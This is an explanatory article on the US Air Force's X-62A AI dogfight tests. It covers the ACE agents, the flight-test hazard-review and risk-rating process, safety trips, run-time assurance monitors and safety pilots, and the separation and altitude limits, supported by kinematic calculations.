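# Safety pilots, flight limits and buildup in AI dogfight tests on the X-62A

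## The aircraft, the AI pilots and the test flights

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Machine-learning software first steered it in flight in December 2022. Col. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, called this the first such use of machine learning on any fighter aircraft in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). In September 2023 the software flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2019. DARPA announced the dogfights seven months after they took place, in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

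Valpiani says in DARPA's video about the programme, which The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* covers at length, that neither civil nor military authorities have a pathway for approving machine learning in flight-critical systems. The test team therefore had to fly software that nobody could certify beforehand and that might do something wrong, and to arrange the aircraft, the crew and the rules so that a wrong move would do no harm. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, told Defense News and other outlets that the dogfights were meant to show that a team could test such software safely in air combat.

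### What a dogfight is

A dogfight, which air forces call within-visual-range combat, is a fight between aircraft whose pilots can see each other. Better sensors and weapons have gradually made beyond-visual-range combat the main kind. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the aim of dogfighting as getting behind the enemy using basic fighter manoeuvres, the combinations of turns, rolls and accelerations that fighter pilots learn in training. From behind, a pilot can aim at an opponent whose own gun points the other way.

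A pilot gets there mostly by turning. To turn hard, the pilot banks the aircraft and pulls back on the stick, which makes the wings produce more lift than the aircraft weighs. The ratio of lift to weight is the load factor, n = L/W, which the crew feel as multiples of gravity, or g. In a level turn at true airspeed V, the turn radius is V²/(g√(n² − 1)) and the turn rate is g√(n² − 1)/V, where g is the acceleration of gravity. At a load factor of 7 and a speed of 400 knots, a fighter flies a circle of about 2,000 feet radius and turns 19 degrees per second. At 500 knots the radius grows to about 3,200 feet and the rate falls to 15 degrees per second. These figures are similar to those in the Air Force's F-16 manual, *MCH 11-F16 Vol 5* (1996), where a defending fighter turns 15 to 20 degrees per second with a radius of roughly 3,000 feet.

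A fast aircraft turns wide, and a very slow one cannot produce enough lift for a hard turn. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speed, altitude, load factor and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) within which a crew may fly it. Outside the envelope, the aircraft can stall, go out of control or suffer structural damage. Dogfights push pilots towards the edges of the envelope because the fighter that can turn more tightly has the advantage.

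Practice fights start from agreed positions. The US Navy's training textbook for the T-45 jet, CNATRA's *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), has a chapter each on offensive, defensive and high-aspect fighting. In offensive and defensive setups, the attacker starts behind the defender in a position called the perch, at 6,000 or 9,000 feet in the Navy's version. A closer start is harder on the defender. Fighter Sweep, a website on military flying, describes an F-16 lesson in defensive flying with starts at 9,000, 6,000 and 3,000 feet. In the X-62A tests, the terms describe the X-62A's role, so it chases the other aircraft in an offensive setup and is chased in a defensive one. In a high-aspect setup, the two aircraft meet nearly nose to nose and neither begins with an advantage.

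A competent pilot may deliberately choose a head-on pass, the most dangerous geometry in a dogfight. When two fighters approach each other on parallel, offset paths, the sideways distance between them is turning room. A pilot with enough of it can begin to turn before the aircraft pass and come out of the turn behind the other. But both pilots can use the same room, and it favours whichever aircraft turns more tightly. The F-16 manual advises a pilot who faces a better-turning opponent, or who has become slow, to fly directly at that opponent and so remove the room. In a head-on pass the speeds of the two aircraft add together, which leaves the least time to correct an error.

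Practice dogfights involve no live missiles, but the aircraft fly as close together as they would in a real fight. Valpiani cited dozens of midair collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, and DARPA's video includes a chart of the accidents and deaths in dogfight training with those two types between 2000 and 2016. Losing track of the other aircraft is a common cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Error Caused F-16 Midair Collision* describes an air combat exercise over Kansas in October 2014 in which a student with 106 hours in the F-16 lost sight of his instructor's jet and hit it. The two were on the same side, and a third F-16 was to play the enemy. Collisions also happen outside dogfights. Air Combat Command's *F-16C Training Midair Collision Accident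 Investigation Released* describes how two F-16Cs collided head-on during night training over Georgia in June 2016 after a pilot failed to keep their flight paths apart. Both pilots ejected with minor injuries.

### The X-62A

The X-62A began as a Block 30 F-16D, the two-seat version of the fighter, and first flew in its modified form in April 1992. Only one exists, and for most of its life it was called VISTA, for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. Its flight-control computers can make it handle like a different aircraft.

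In 1993 engineers removed the VISTA equipment and fitted a nozzle that could swivel the engine's exhaust, to study what thrust vectoring might bring to air combat. The aircraft made 95 flights in that form, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*. Engineers removed the nozzle at the end of 1994 and reinstalled the VISTA equipment, according to AIN's *VISTA Testbed becomes X-62A, Joins Skyborg Effort* (2021). The Test Pilot School then used the jet for decades as a teaching aircraft. It gave almost a thousand students and staff practice in testing aircraft with dangerously poor handling, according to Casem's *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A* (2021). The school had therefore been flying this aircraft under control laws that might behave badly, with a crew ready to deal with them, long before anyone put a neural network on board.

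The Air Force renamed the jet X-62A in June 2021, during an upgrade that replaced its simulation computers and added the System for Autonomous Control of Simulation, which lets outside software fly the aircraft. The original reason for adding the system was the Air Force Research Laboratory's Skyborg project, which was developing software for uncrewed aircraft. In DARPA's video, Que Harris, the lead flight-controls engineer for the X-62A at Lockheed Martin, describes the result as a "sandbox for autonomy" in which the AI sends its commands as though to a simulated model and the aircraft flies as the model would. In the December 2022 tests, the X-62A, itself a heavily modified F-16, imitated an ordinary F-16.

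The Test Pilot School operates the X-62A with support from Calspan and Lockheed Martin. Flight crew sit in both seats on AI flights. Defense News reported that the two pilots monitored the aircraft's systems and switched between AI programs to compare them. At least one is a safety pilot, who can disconnect the AI and fly the aircraft by hand. When Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew as a passenger in May 2024, he sat in front and the safety pilot sat behind, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.

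### The agents and the teams behind them

The software that flew the aircraft is an agent, a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, here a fighter's manoeuvres, to reach a set goal. Shield AI, one of the companies that built agents for ACE, compared each agent to a different pilot in an interview for The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024). Earlier automatic systems in aircraft follow rules that experts write out as "if this, then that". The ACE agents learned most of their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task in simulation and a numerical score, the reward, strengthens whatever worked. Hefron put the number of simulated runs in the billions. Shield AI says it combines this method with hand-written rules of thumb, so an "AI pilot" can be more than a neural network.

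ACE's agents came out of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, in which AI agents from eight invited teams flew simulated F-16s against one another. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. Shield AI bought Heron the following year. The winning agent was far from ready to fly an aircraft with a crew aboard, because its training had not included the safety rules that human pilots follow, or even the limits that keep them from damaging the jet.

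EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for the X-62A's first AI flights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). All four took part again in September 2023, when the Johns Hopkins agent served as a benchmark for the others, according to Aerospace America. Shield AI was the only AI company DARPA kept for the programme's final phase. Among the partners that did not build agents, the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory put sensors on Air Force test pilots in small L-29 jets to measure how much they trusted an AI that was doing the dogfighting.

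### Three test windows

Each flight included many test points, which are planned manoeuvres or engagements that the crew fly under stated conditions to collect data. On Kendall's flight, the test points were parts of a dogfight.

The first window ran from 1 to 16 December 2022 and comprised 12 flights shared by two programmes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. ACE's agents flew within visual range against computer-simulated opponents. The laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, flew one-against-one engagements beyond visual range, also against a simulated enemy. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes, and sometimes both programmes completed tests within hours of each other. *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*, published by The Debrief, reports that the agents flew the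 aircraft for more than 17 hours in total. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on smaller aircraft first, but it skipped that phase because the X-62A was available, which Hefron said saved a year or more.

The second window was in April 2023. In the third, in September, the X-62A flew for two weeks against a real F-16 with a pilot in it. The team moved from defensive to offensive setups and then to nose-to-nose passes. Over the whole campaign, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, often overnight, and sometimes loaded the new version while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air. Hefron and Valpiani declined to say how often the AI won; Hefron cited classification.

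Accounts disagree on the number of flights. The official release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), gives 21 for the campaign, and DefenseScoop, Defense News and Shield AI date those flights to between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine says the X-62A completed 21 flights before the dogfights, which would make the September flights additional. The first reading is better supported. On that reading, if the 21 are ACE's alone, at least nine took place in April and September, because ACE shared the 12 flights in December with the laboratory's programme. It is unclear how many of the April and September flights were against the live F-16.

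Sources also disagree about speed. Lt. Col. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said that the aircraft came "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour", whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. The magazine's figure is hard to believe for a close fight, because even a 7 g turn at Mach 2 has a radius of about three miles. Karlen's number makes most sense as a closure rate, the speed at which the gap between the aircraft shrinks. The F-16 manual recommends about 500 knots for entering a turning fight, and two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed close at some 1,150 miles per hour. At 1,200 miles per hour, they would close a 2,000-foot gap in just over a second.

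After these tests, the X-62A's AI made 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet over eight flights, in a series that ended in April 2026 (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying one of a separate group of F-16s that the Air Force had converted for such work. By September, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

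According to Kohler's release, the pilots on board never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights of the 2022–2023 campaign, and Hefron said they never had to take control from the AI. Valpiani said there were "no violations of the training rules", the Air Force's peacetime rules for practice air combat, and credited the X-62A's safety features with letting the team take greater technical risks. Hefron said the team met no major issues in the December 2022 flights, though it found some differences from the simulations. The Defense Department's programme update credited the team with new methods for training and testing agents to respect the flight envelope, avoid collisions with the ground and other aircraft, and obey combat training rules. Kendall said the team had flown dynamic combat manoeuvres safely and had complied with American norms for the safe and ethical use of autonomous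 technology.

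## Listing the hazards and rating the risk

Before an experimental flight at Edwards, the test team lists what could go wrong, independent reviewers check the list, and a commander signs to accept the remaining risk. The Air Force Test Center (2022), which manages the Air Force's flight testing, sets out this process in its instruction *Test Safety Review Policy*. The current edition at the time of the 2023 flights was dated 23 November 2022, eight days before the X-62A's first window of AI flights opened, so the December 2022 tests were probably reviewed under the 2018 edition. The 2023 flights also came under a local supplement issued that February by the 412th Test Wing (2023), which is responsible for testing at Edwards. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) was still based on the November 2022 edition. The rules for writing hazard sheets are public, but the Air Force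 has not published the sheets for the dogfights.

### From test plan to hazard list

A hazard is any condition that could cause a mishap, the Air Force's word for an accident. The Air Force Test Center asks teams to list only the hazards that the test creates or makes worse. Bird strikes and collisions with passing aircraft are normally left out because F-16 crews run those risks on every flight, unless the test exposes the crew to more of them than usual. Hazards in the first tests of a new system always belong on the list, because nobody has yet established what normal operation of that system is.

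An AI pilot is clearly a new system. Collision with the opposing F-16 is harder to classify, because human pilots run that risk whenever they practise dogfighting. It belongs on the hazard list to the extent that the agent makes it more likely, and much of the later argument about "low risk" depends on how large the team thinks that increase is.

Each hazard usually gets its own sheet, called a test hazard analysis. The team records the hazard's causes, its effect if uncontrolled, and two kinds of action. Minimising procedures, such as keeping a minimum distance between aircraft, stop a cause from producing the hazard. Corrective actions, such as an emergency turn away, stop a hazard that has occurred from ending in an accident. Demsher tells authors to write both as orders that state who acts, when and how often. A line containing "if able" does not count as a reliable requirement.

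The best control is to design the test so that the hazard cannot arise, which may mean not flying it. Next comes a change of method, such as buildup (flying the least risky conditions first), then safety devices, then warnings and live monitoring. Procedures and training come last, for cases where the team cannot practically change the design or method. The X-62A's safety trips, which automatically disconnect the agent when the aircraft nears a limit, are safety devices. An instruction that the safety pilot shall take over in some situation is a procedure. A team that relies mainly on one person's vigilance is using the least preferred kind of control and should have a reason for doing so.

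The reviewers, who must have no stake in the test's success, then go through the sheets. The chair of their board must be a government employee outside the control of the organisation running the test. If the reviewers cannot agree on a rating, the chair decides and records the disagreement for the commander who will sign.

### Severity, probability and signature

The team gives every hazard a severity and a probability, judging both with all the controls in place. A catastrophic mishap kills or permanently disables someone, or destroys an aircraft. A critical one causes severe injury or damage of $600,000 to $2.5 million, and the marginal and negligible grades cover smaller harm. The probability applies to the whole period for which the commander accepts the risk, so a campaign of twenty flights has to meet the same figure as a single flight. The Air Force Test Center combines the two in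 a matrix:

| Chance of a mishap during the approved test | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: more than 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| B: 1% to 10% | High | High | Medium | Low |
| C: 0.1% to 1% | High | Medium | Low | Negligible |
| D: one in a million to 0.1% | Medium | Low | Negligible | Negligible |
| E: less than one in a million | Low | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

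The left-hand column matters most for a dogfight. A hazard that could kill someone rates low only at level E, where the team may assume that the accident will not happen. The whole test is rated at least as high as its worst hazard. It can be rated higher because the reviewers also weigh the test's complexity and the chance of unforeseen hazards.

A squadron commander can approve a low-risk test, and a group commander a medium-risk one. The commander of the Test Center decides on high-risk tests and may delegate that decision to the commander of the test wing. According to Demsher, the commandant of the Test Pilot School ranks as a group commander and may approve the low- and medium-risk tests in the school's curriculum and staff projects. If the AI flights were run as a staff project, the officer in charge of the X-62A could also have accepted the risk of flying it, which would make the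 independent board the main outside check.

Approval can also lapse in the middle of a campaign. If the aircraft exceeds a safety limit, behaves worse than the simulation predicted or runs into a hazard whose cause nobody understands, the team has to stop the affected test points. Only the approving commander or someone more senior can restart them. The safety plan also goes back for review when the team adds test conditions, alters controls or discovers new hazards.

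These rules affect how a team should protect itself from software that keeps changing, as ACE's did. If the safety plan had relied on the agent behaving well, the team would have had to recheck the plan with each new version. Controls outside the agent, such as the safety trips, the crew and the rules for the opposing pilot, stay valid across versions as long as the new code doesn't affect them.

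### Finding the causes

Hazard sheets work well for a hazard with a known cause, such as worn brakes, but less well for accidents in which every part works as designed and the parts interact badly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies a different method to a planned flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed leader. The wingman would be either the X-62A or a Calspan Learjet, with a safety pilot and a test engineer on board.

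The method starts from the losses the team wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The analysts then draw a diagram showing who or what sends commands to whom or what, and what information comes back. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to keep it up for the wrong length of time. They work out how each dangerous case, called an "unsafe control action", could happen and write a requirement to prevent it.

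Hobbs and colleagues listed six hazards. Four are physical: coming too close to another aircraft or the ground, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and manoeuvring violently enough to injure the crew or damage the aircraft. The other two are losing the test data and failing to carry out the planned test. These count as hazards partly because repeating the flight exposes the crew to risk again.

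The analysis assumes favourable conditions. The flights would take place by day and in visual weather, inside a fixed altitude band that rules out hitting the ground. The two aircraft would fly alone except for a photo aircraft at a safe distance, and there would be no adversary. The leader would fly a planned manoeuvre predictably, and the wingman would be mainly responsible for avoiding a collision. The safety pilot, the last line of defence, could take control at any moment. The analysis also assumes that someone in the air or on the ground would notice if any of these conditions no longer held.

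Within those assumptions, the wingman has three layers of protection. A run-time assurance system, a simple monitor that checks the network's commands and corrects dangerous ones, keeps the wingman away from the leader and inside the permitted airspace. The aircraft's safety trips track its own motion, including angle of attack, sideslip and speed. The safety pilot watches everything else and backs up the monitor. In this design the trips do not track the other aircraft, so only the monitor and the pilot protect against a collision caused by the network.

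The unsafe control actions describe how each layer could fail. The network might command a path into the leader because its training included no penalty for coming close. The monitor might do the same if the leader's position report were wrong or late, or if the leader's position and speed were measured at different times. Someone might enter the minimum distance in the wrong units, or switch the monitor off and then back on when the aircraft were already too close. A display might show the crew that the computer was flying when it was not. The pilot might take over too late after losing sight of the leader, or be unfit to take over because the network's maneuvers, though within its limits, had worn the pilot out. Taking over too early would be safe but would spoil the test point.

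Many of the proposed remedies hand the aircraft to the safety pilot. For example, the switch that selects who is flying should default to the pilot after a fault, and the pilot should end the test after losing sight of the leader for too long. This makes sense because a trained human is the most adaptable part of the system, but it concentrates the remaining risk in one person. Have Raider, an earlier Test Pilot School project that flew the same jet with a conventional controller, also relied on the safety pilot to avoid collisions. Its automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted.

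Several of the assumptions fail in a dogfight, because the opponent is trying to win and does not fly a planned path, and both aircraft deliberately manoeuvre close to each other. The list of causes still applies well enough to the ACE flights, but a dogfight team would have to make a new argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### An illustration: collision in a head-on pass

The sheet below is an invented example. It follows the Test Center's format and borrows some causes from the Have Leash analysis, but it does not reproduce the ACE team's own controls. The hazard is that the X-62A and the F-16 pass closer than the agreed minimum in a nose-to-nose engagement. The effect is a collision that destroys both aircraft and may kill everyone aboard.

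| Cause | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error: the agent turns across the F-16's path to gain an advantage | Penalise close passes in training; let a separate monitor override the agent; fly against simulated opponents first | A situation that the simulations never contained |
| Wrong data on the opponent: the F-16's reported position is late or false | Check the report against a second sensor and against what the pilots see; stop the pass if the data drop out | Errors small enough to get through the check |
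| Opponent error: the F-16 pilot loses sight or turns the wrong way | Agree beforehand on which side to pass; call "knock-it-off", which stops the fight at once, on losing sight | Both crews losing sight at the same moment |
| Late takeover: the safety pilot reacts when there is no room left | Set a point before the pass by which the pilot must either see a safe miss or take control | Misjudging the miss distance at high closure rate |

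The four causes are less independent than they appear in the table. If the monitor relies on the same position report as the agent, one false report can make both fail. The only protection left is then the pilots' eyesight, which sun glare or a blind spot can also block.

Late takeover is the cause that a team is most likely to underestimate, because the safety pilot may have to act when the other aircraft is still more than a mile away. Lt. Col. Karlen's figure of 1,200 miles per hour, read as a closure rate, is 1,760 feet per second. Suppose that the aircraft are on a collision course, the F-16 pilot does nothing, and the safety pilot wants to miss by 500 feet. A level turn at a load factor of 5 accelerates the aircraft sideways at g√(n² − 1), or about 158 feet per second squared. At that acceleration, moving 500 feet sideways takes about 2.5 seconds (d = ½at²). Assuming one more second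 for the pilot to notice, disconnect the agent and roll into the turn, the gap shrinks by about 6,200 feet over the full 3.5 seconds.

At that range a dangerous pass and a good one look much alike. A rule that the safety pilot takes over when the aircraft come too close is therefore useless in a head-on pass, and the rule has to be based on where the aircraft will be. A better control, which ranks higher on the Test Center's list, is to start the aircraft on offset paths so that they miss each other if both fly straight. But the offset also gives the agent room to turn, so it reduces the hazard without removing it.

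These controls can reduce the probability of a collision, but its severity stays catastrophic. Without them, head-on passes flown by an untried agent would plausibly sit at level B or worse, which is high risk. With them, the choice is between D and E. The Air Force Test Center's example of level D is an activity near design limits that others have done before without trouble, and its example of level E is an activity within design limits that normal procedures cover. A head-on pass between two human pilots fits level E. With a neural network flying one of the aircraft, a cautious board would start at D, which means medium risk and a group commander's signature. To reach E, the team has to argue that the crew and the limits would make almost any mistake by the agent harmless.

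### What "low risk" means

The ACE team appears to have made that argument successfully. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and a safety pilot on the programme, told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that every flight test had been "low risk". He meant that flying a given test point was no riskier than flying an F-16 normally, even though the team was handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". His main reason was the aircraft's safety trips, which monitor more than 200 limits. Engineers had proved the trips in the late 1990s, and the 2022 upgrade of the aircraft did not change them.

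Gray's definition is close to the official one, in which a low-risk test carries little or no more risk than normal operations after all precautions, but it fits the numbers in the matrix less well. If the dozens of F-16 and F/A-18 midair collisions that Valpiani cited came to 36, and the two fleets flew ten million hours in the same decades, 21 one-hour flights at that average rate would carry a collision risk of about one in 13,000. That is level D and therefore medium risk. Practice dogfights are probably more dangerous than the average flight hour. On these assumptions, ordinary dogfighting between human pilots would not qualify as low risk by the matrix's numbers.

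The two standards agree only if the team leaves the ordinary collision risk off its sheets and rates the risk that the test adds. This reading follows from the rule about listing hazards, and the handbook supports it indirectly. Demsher tells reviewers to rely on the verbal descriptions because test programmes can rarely compute meaningful probabilities. Gray's statement then means that the agent added almost nothing to a risk that fighter pilots already accept, not that a collision was a one-in-a-million event.

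For the dogfights, even this narrower claim depends on three conditions. First, the trips have to act before the aircraft reaches a state from which it cannot recover. Gray says that after a trip things still seem to be going wrong at first and improve only slowly, so the crew need spare height and distance from the F-16 whenever a trip might occur. Second, the safety pilot has to cover the dangers that the trips do not monitor while the agent is flying. A pilot who makes a hard turn can brace for it and look the right way, but a safety pilot may learn of the agent's turn only when it starts. Third, the human in the F-16 has to be able to read the agent's behaviour well enough that the usual habits for avoiding a collision still work. The trips' long record provides little evidence about the last two conditions, because it comes from an aircraft that spent most of those years imitating other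 aircraft, with no opponent nearby.

In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes Valpiani as saying that the X-62's limits mean the aircraft and its crew are "never really at risk". The review process has no rating for zero risk. Its lowest rating for a hazard that could kill someone is "low", and the Air Force Test Center warns its teams against assuming that a test is safe because reviewers have approved it.

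### Approval without certification

Valpiani also told reporters in April 2024 that machine learning has no certification route, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. This is consistent with the low risk rating, because a test approval covers one safety plan, with its aircraft, crew and limits, and the team must review the plan at least every three years. Certification would have to show that the software is safe without a safety pilot ready to take over.

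Machine learning makes risk hard to rate because people struggle to inspect how a trained network reaches its decisions and because, as Valpiani told Prince, the same request can produce two completely different outcomes. Testing alone cannot solve this. Hobbs and colleagues note that showing an autonomous control system to be safe by traditional verification might take hundreds of billions of hours. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had long been prohibited because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A supplied that control, which was enough to allow a test.

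The 2026 AI flights against the T-38 and on the converted F-16s were also tests. A team can fly them under the same kind of approval, so they are not evidence that a certification route has opened since Valpiani spoke.

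## Setting limits on separation, altitude, speed and g

A rule to keep a minimum distance between the aircraft is usable only once the test team has chosen that distance. The X-62A team could start from the peacetime limits under which fighter pilots already practise dogfighting, but it had to decide which of them to tighten for an AI pilot and how early someone would have to act to keep each limit from being broken.

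### The limits for human pilots

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) contains the training rules that, according to Valpiani, nobody violated during the campaign. The current edition came out on 29 November 2022, two days before the X-62A's first period of AI flights began. The 412th Test Wing's safety handbook draws on this publication, so test planners at Edwards and pilots in ordinary squadrons get the same rules.

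The U.S. Air Force's *F-16—Operations Procedures* (2026) sets limits specific to the F-16. The 2020 edition was in force during the 2023 dogfights, but the 2026 edition's list of changes includes none of the limits below, so the same numbers probably applied.

| What the limit covers | Limit | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between aircraft, ordinary daytime practice | 500 feet | Training rules |
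| Distance at night, in poor weather, or with students in basic and qualification courses | 1,000 feet | Training rules |
| Lowest altitude for unlimited manoeuvring | 5,000 feet above the ground | Training rules |
| Lowest altitude for practising advanced handling | 10,000 feet above the ground | F-16 procedures |
| Lowest altitude for starting a practice dive recovery | 15,000 feet above the ground | F-16 procedures |
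| Head-on gun attack | Stop inside 9,000 feet | Training rules |
| Head-on missile attack with the nose on the target | Stop before 9,000 feet | Training rules |
| Low airspeed | Correct it when the low-speed warning tone sounds | F-16 procedures |
| Load factor beyond the aircraft's limit | End the mission and land | F-16 procedures |

"Unlimited" in the third row means a practice fight in which pilots may manoeuvre as hard as the aircraft allows. It requires five nautical miles of visibility, a visible horizon and wide clearance from clouds. A "limited" fight ends when the defender has turned through 180 degrees or when the two aircraft swap roles. Below 5,000 feet, the rules forbid unlimited fights and rolling manoeuvres, and a defender may turn only level or climbing. A test team can use these categories to restrict how the opponent manoeuvres as well as how close it comes.

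Pilots describe the direction of an attack by its aspect, the angle between the attacker's position and the target's tail. At 0 degrees the attacker is directly behind the target, and at 180 degrees the aircraft are nose to nose. The rule on head-on gun attacks applies at aspects above 135 degrees. To hit with a gun, a pilot has to aim slightly ahead of the target, which puts the attacking aircraft close to a collision course.

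The rules also make head-on passes more predictable. Each aircraft keeps to the right unless that would make the paths cross, and the one with its nose higher tries to go over the top if it has the speed. Every pilot must assume that the opponent has not seen them. An attacker who loses sight of the defender says so by radio and turns away from the defender's last known position. A defender who loses both sight of the attacker and situational awareness flies predictably. For an agent, the equivalent of losing sight is losing reliable information about the opponent's position, and the test team must decide in advance what the agent does then.

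Two radio calls stop a fight. "Knock-it-off" ends the whole scenario. Pilots call it when a dangerous situation is developing, an unexpected aircraft enters the area, the weather falls below the minimum, a malfunction affects safety, or someone loses situational awareness. They also call it when they have met the training goals or can no longer meet them. Everyone acknowledges by call sign, stops manoeuvring, separates their flight paths and goes to a safe altitude. Nobody restarts without spoken clearance from whoever leads the flight or exercise. "Terminate" ends a single engagement when safety is not at stake, for example when an aircraft has gone below the minimum altitude or inside the minimum range without creating a danger.

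When software is flying, loss of situational awareness should include cases where the people on board have no idea what the agent is about to do, although they may know exactly where both aircraft are. A test plan should treat this as a reason to stop, even if the aircraft is within every numerical limit.

### What is public about the X-62A's limits

The only published limits on distance and altitude come from *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI's case study of its work on the aircraft. The knock-it-off criteria it lists included a floor of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from any other aircraft. Shield AI does not specify which flights these limits applied to, or whether the altitude is above ground or sea level.

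Both figures are twice the ordinary ones for daytime dogfighting. Training rules require 1,000 feet for students, and a crewed aircraft keeps the same distance from a remotely piloted one once its pilot has it in sight and is in radio contact. (Before any contact, the crewed aircraft stays 1,000 feet above or below the other's expected altitudes, or five nautical miles to the side.) If the 10,000 feet is measured from the ground, it matches the F-16 minimum for practising advanced handling. Shield AI does not explain its numbers, but the Air Force already uses these values when it expects pilot mistakes or aircraft trouble.

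Calling them knock-it-off criteria is also stricter than the rules, which would treat a harmless breach of either one only as a reason to terminate. Either the team treated every breach as a safety matter, or Shield AI used the term loosely.

The other public figures are distances the aircraft reached, which don't reveal much about the limits. Kohler reports that in the nose-to-nose engagements of September 2023 the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, and gives their speed as 1,200 miles per hour. The minimum separation allowed could have been 2,000, 1,000 or 500 feet.

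Copp (2024) reports in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that the X-62A and a crewed F-16 raced "within 1,000 feet of each other" during Frank Kendall's flight in May 2024. Taken literally, that distance would breach Shield AI's separation limit, but it is a round number in a news report, and nobody has said that the same limit applied that day. In its account of the flight, the Air Force Test Center mentions only "a simulated threat", which could mean the F-16 playing an enemy or a computer-generated opponent.

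The 1,200 miles per hour is probably a closure rate, although none of the official statements makes this clear and Valpiani's version in Defense News reads as though each jet flew that fast. Copp's report that the X-62A flew at more than 550 miles per hour with Kendall aboard supports the closure-rate reading, since two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed close at more than 1,100. The "Mach 2" in Air & Space Forces Magazine fits neither reading, because at 20,000 feet 1,200 miles per hour is about Mach 1.7 and half that speed is about Mach 0.85.

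The figure also cannot be the closure rate at the closest point, because the distance between the aircraft has stopped shrinking by then and the rate is zero. Kohler's statement most naturally means that the aircraft approached each other at 1,200 miles per hour and passed with 2,000 feet between their paths, which is a fairly comfortable margin. Two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would be in much more danger.

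### How much time a distance buys

The next table compares a head-on collision course at 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second) with a tail chase in which the attacker is 100 knots (169 feet per second) faster than the defender. The third column shows how far one aircraft could move sideways in the head-on case if it began a level 5 g turn with no delay for reacting or rolling.

| Distance left | Time to collision, head-on | Sideways movement in that time at 5 g | Time to collision, from behind |
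|---|---|---|---|
| 500 feet | 0.3 seconds | 6 feet | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 feet | 0.6 seconds | 25 feet | 6 seconds |
| 2,000 feet | 1.1 seconds | 100 feet | 12 seconds |
| 9,000 feet | 5.1 seconds | 1,900 feet | 53 seconds |

A 1,000-foot knock-it-off criterion cannot prevent a collision between two aircraft on a head-on collision course. Saying "knock it off" takes about a second, and by then the aircraft have met. Even if one aircraft turned instantly at 1,000 feet, it would move less than its own wingspan, about 33 feet for an F-16, before they met. In a head-on pass, the criterion can only stop the next pass, after one that came too close without an accident. In a tail chase, the same 1,000 feet leaves six seconds, enough for the safety pilot to notice, take over and turn away.

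The 9,000-foot cut-off for head-on gun attacks leaves time to avoid a collision. An attacker who takes a second to react and then turns at 5 g will have moved about 1,300 feet sideways by the time the two aircraft would have met, more than twice the ordinary minimum separation. The training rules do not include the Air Force's reasons for choosing 9,000 feet, but the figure is about right for two fast jets and an attentive pilot.

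A team can choose its own distance using the earlier head-on calculation, which gave about 6,200 feet for a miss of 500 feet. With the same 5 g turn and one-second reaction time, a miss of 1,000 feet requires about 8,000 feet. Slower reactions, a gentler turn or a higher closure rate all increase the distance.

### Fixed distance or predicted miss

An 8,000-foot separation limit would make head-on fights impossible, because the crew would have to stop every pass at that distance, even when the aircraft were going to miss each other by a wide margin. It would also make tail chases pointless, because gun attacks from behind happen well inside that range, while the aircraft are still many seconds from any possible collision.

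The alternative is to set a minimum for the predicted miss distance, which is how close the aircraft will come if both hold their course and speed. If **r** is the position of the F-16 relative to the X-62A and **v** is the rate at which that position changes, the aircraft will be closest after a time t = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|², at a distance of |**r** + **v**t|. For example, suppose an F-16 is 6,000 feet ahead and closing head-on at 1,760 feet per second. If its path is offset by 1,200 feet, the aircraft will pass 1,200 feet apart in 3.4 seconds and the fight can continue. If the offset is 300 feet, the safety pilot should already be turning, but a fixed distance limit would treat both cases alike.

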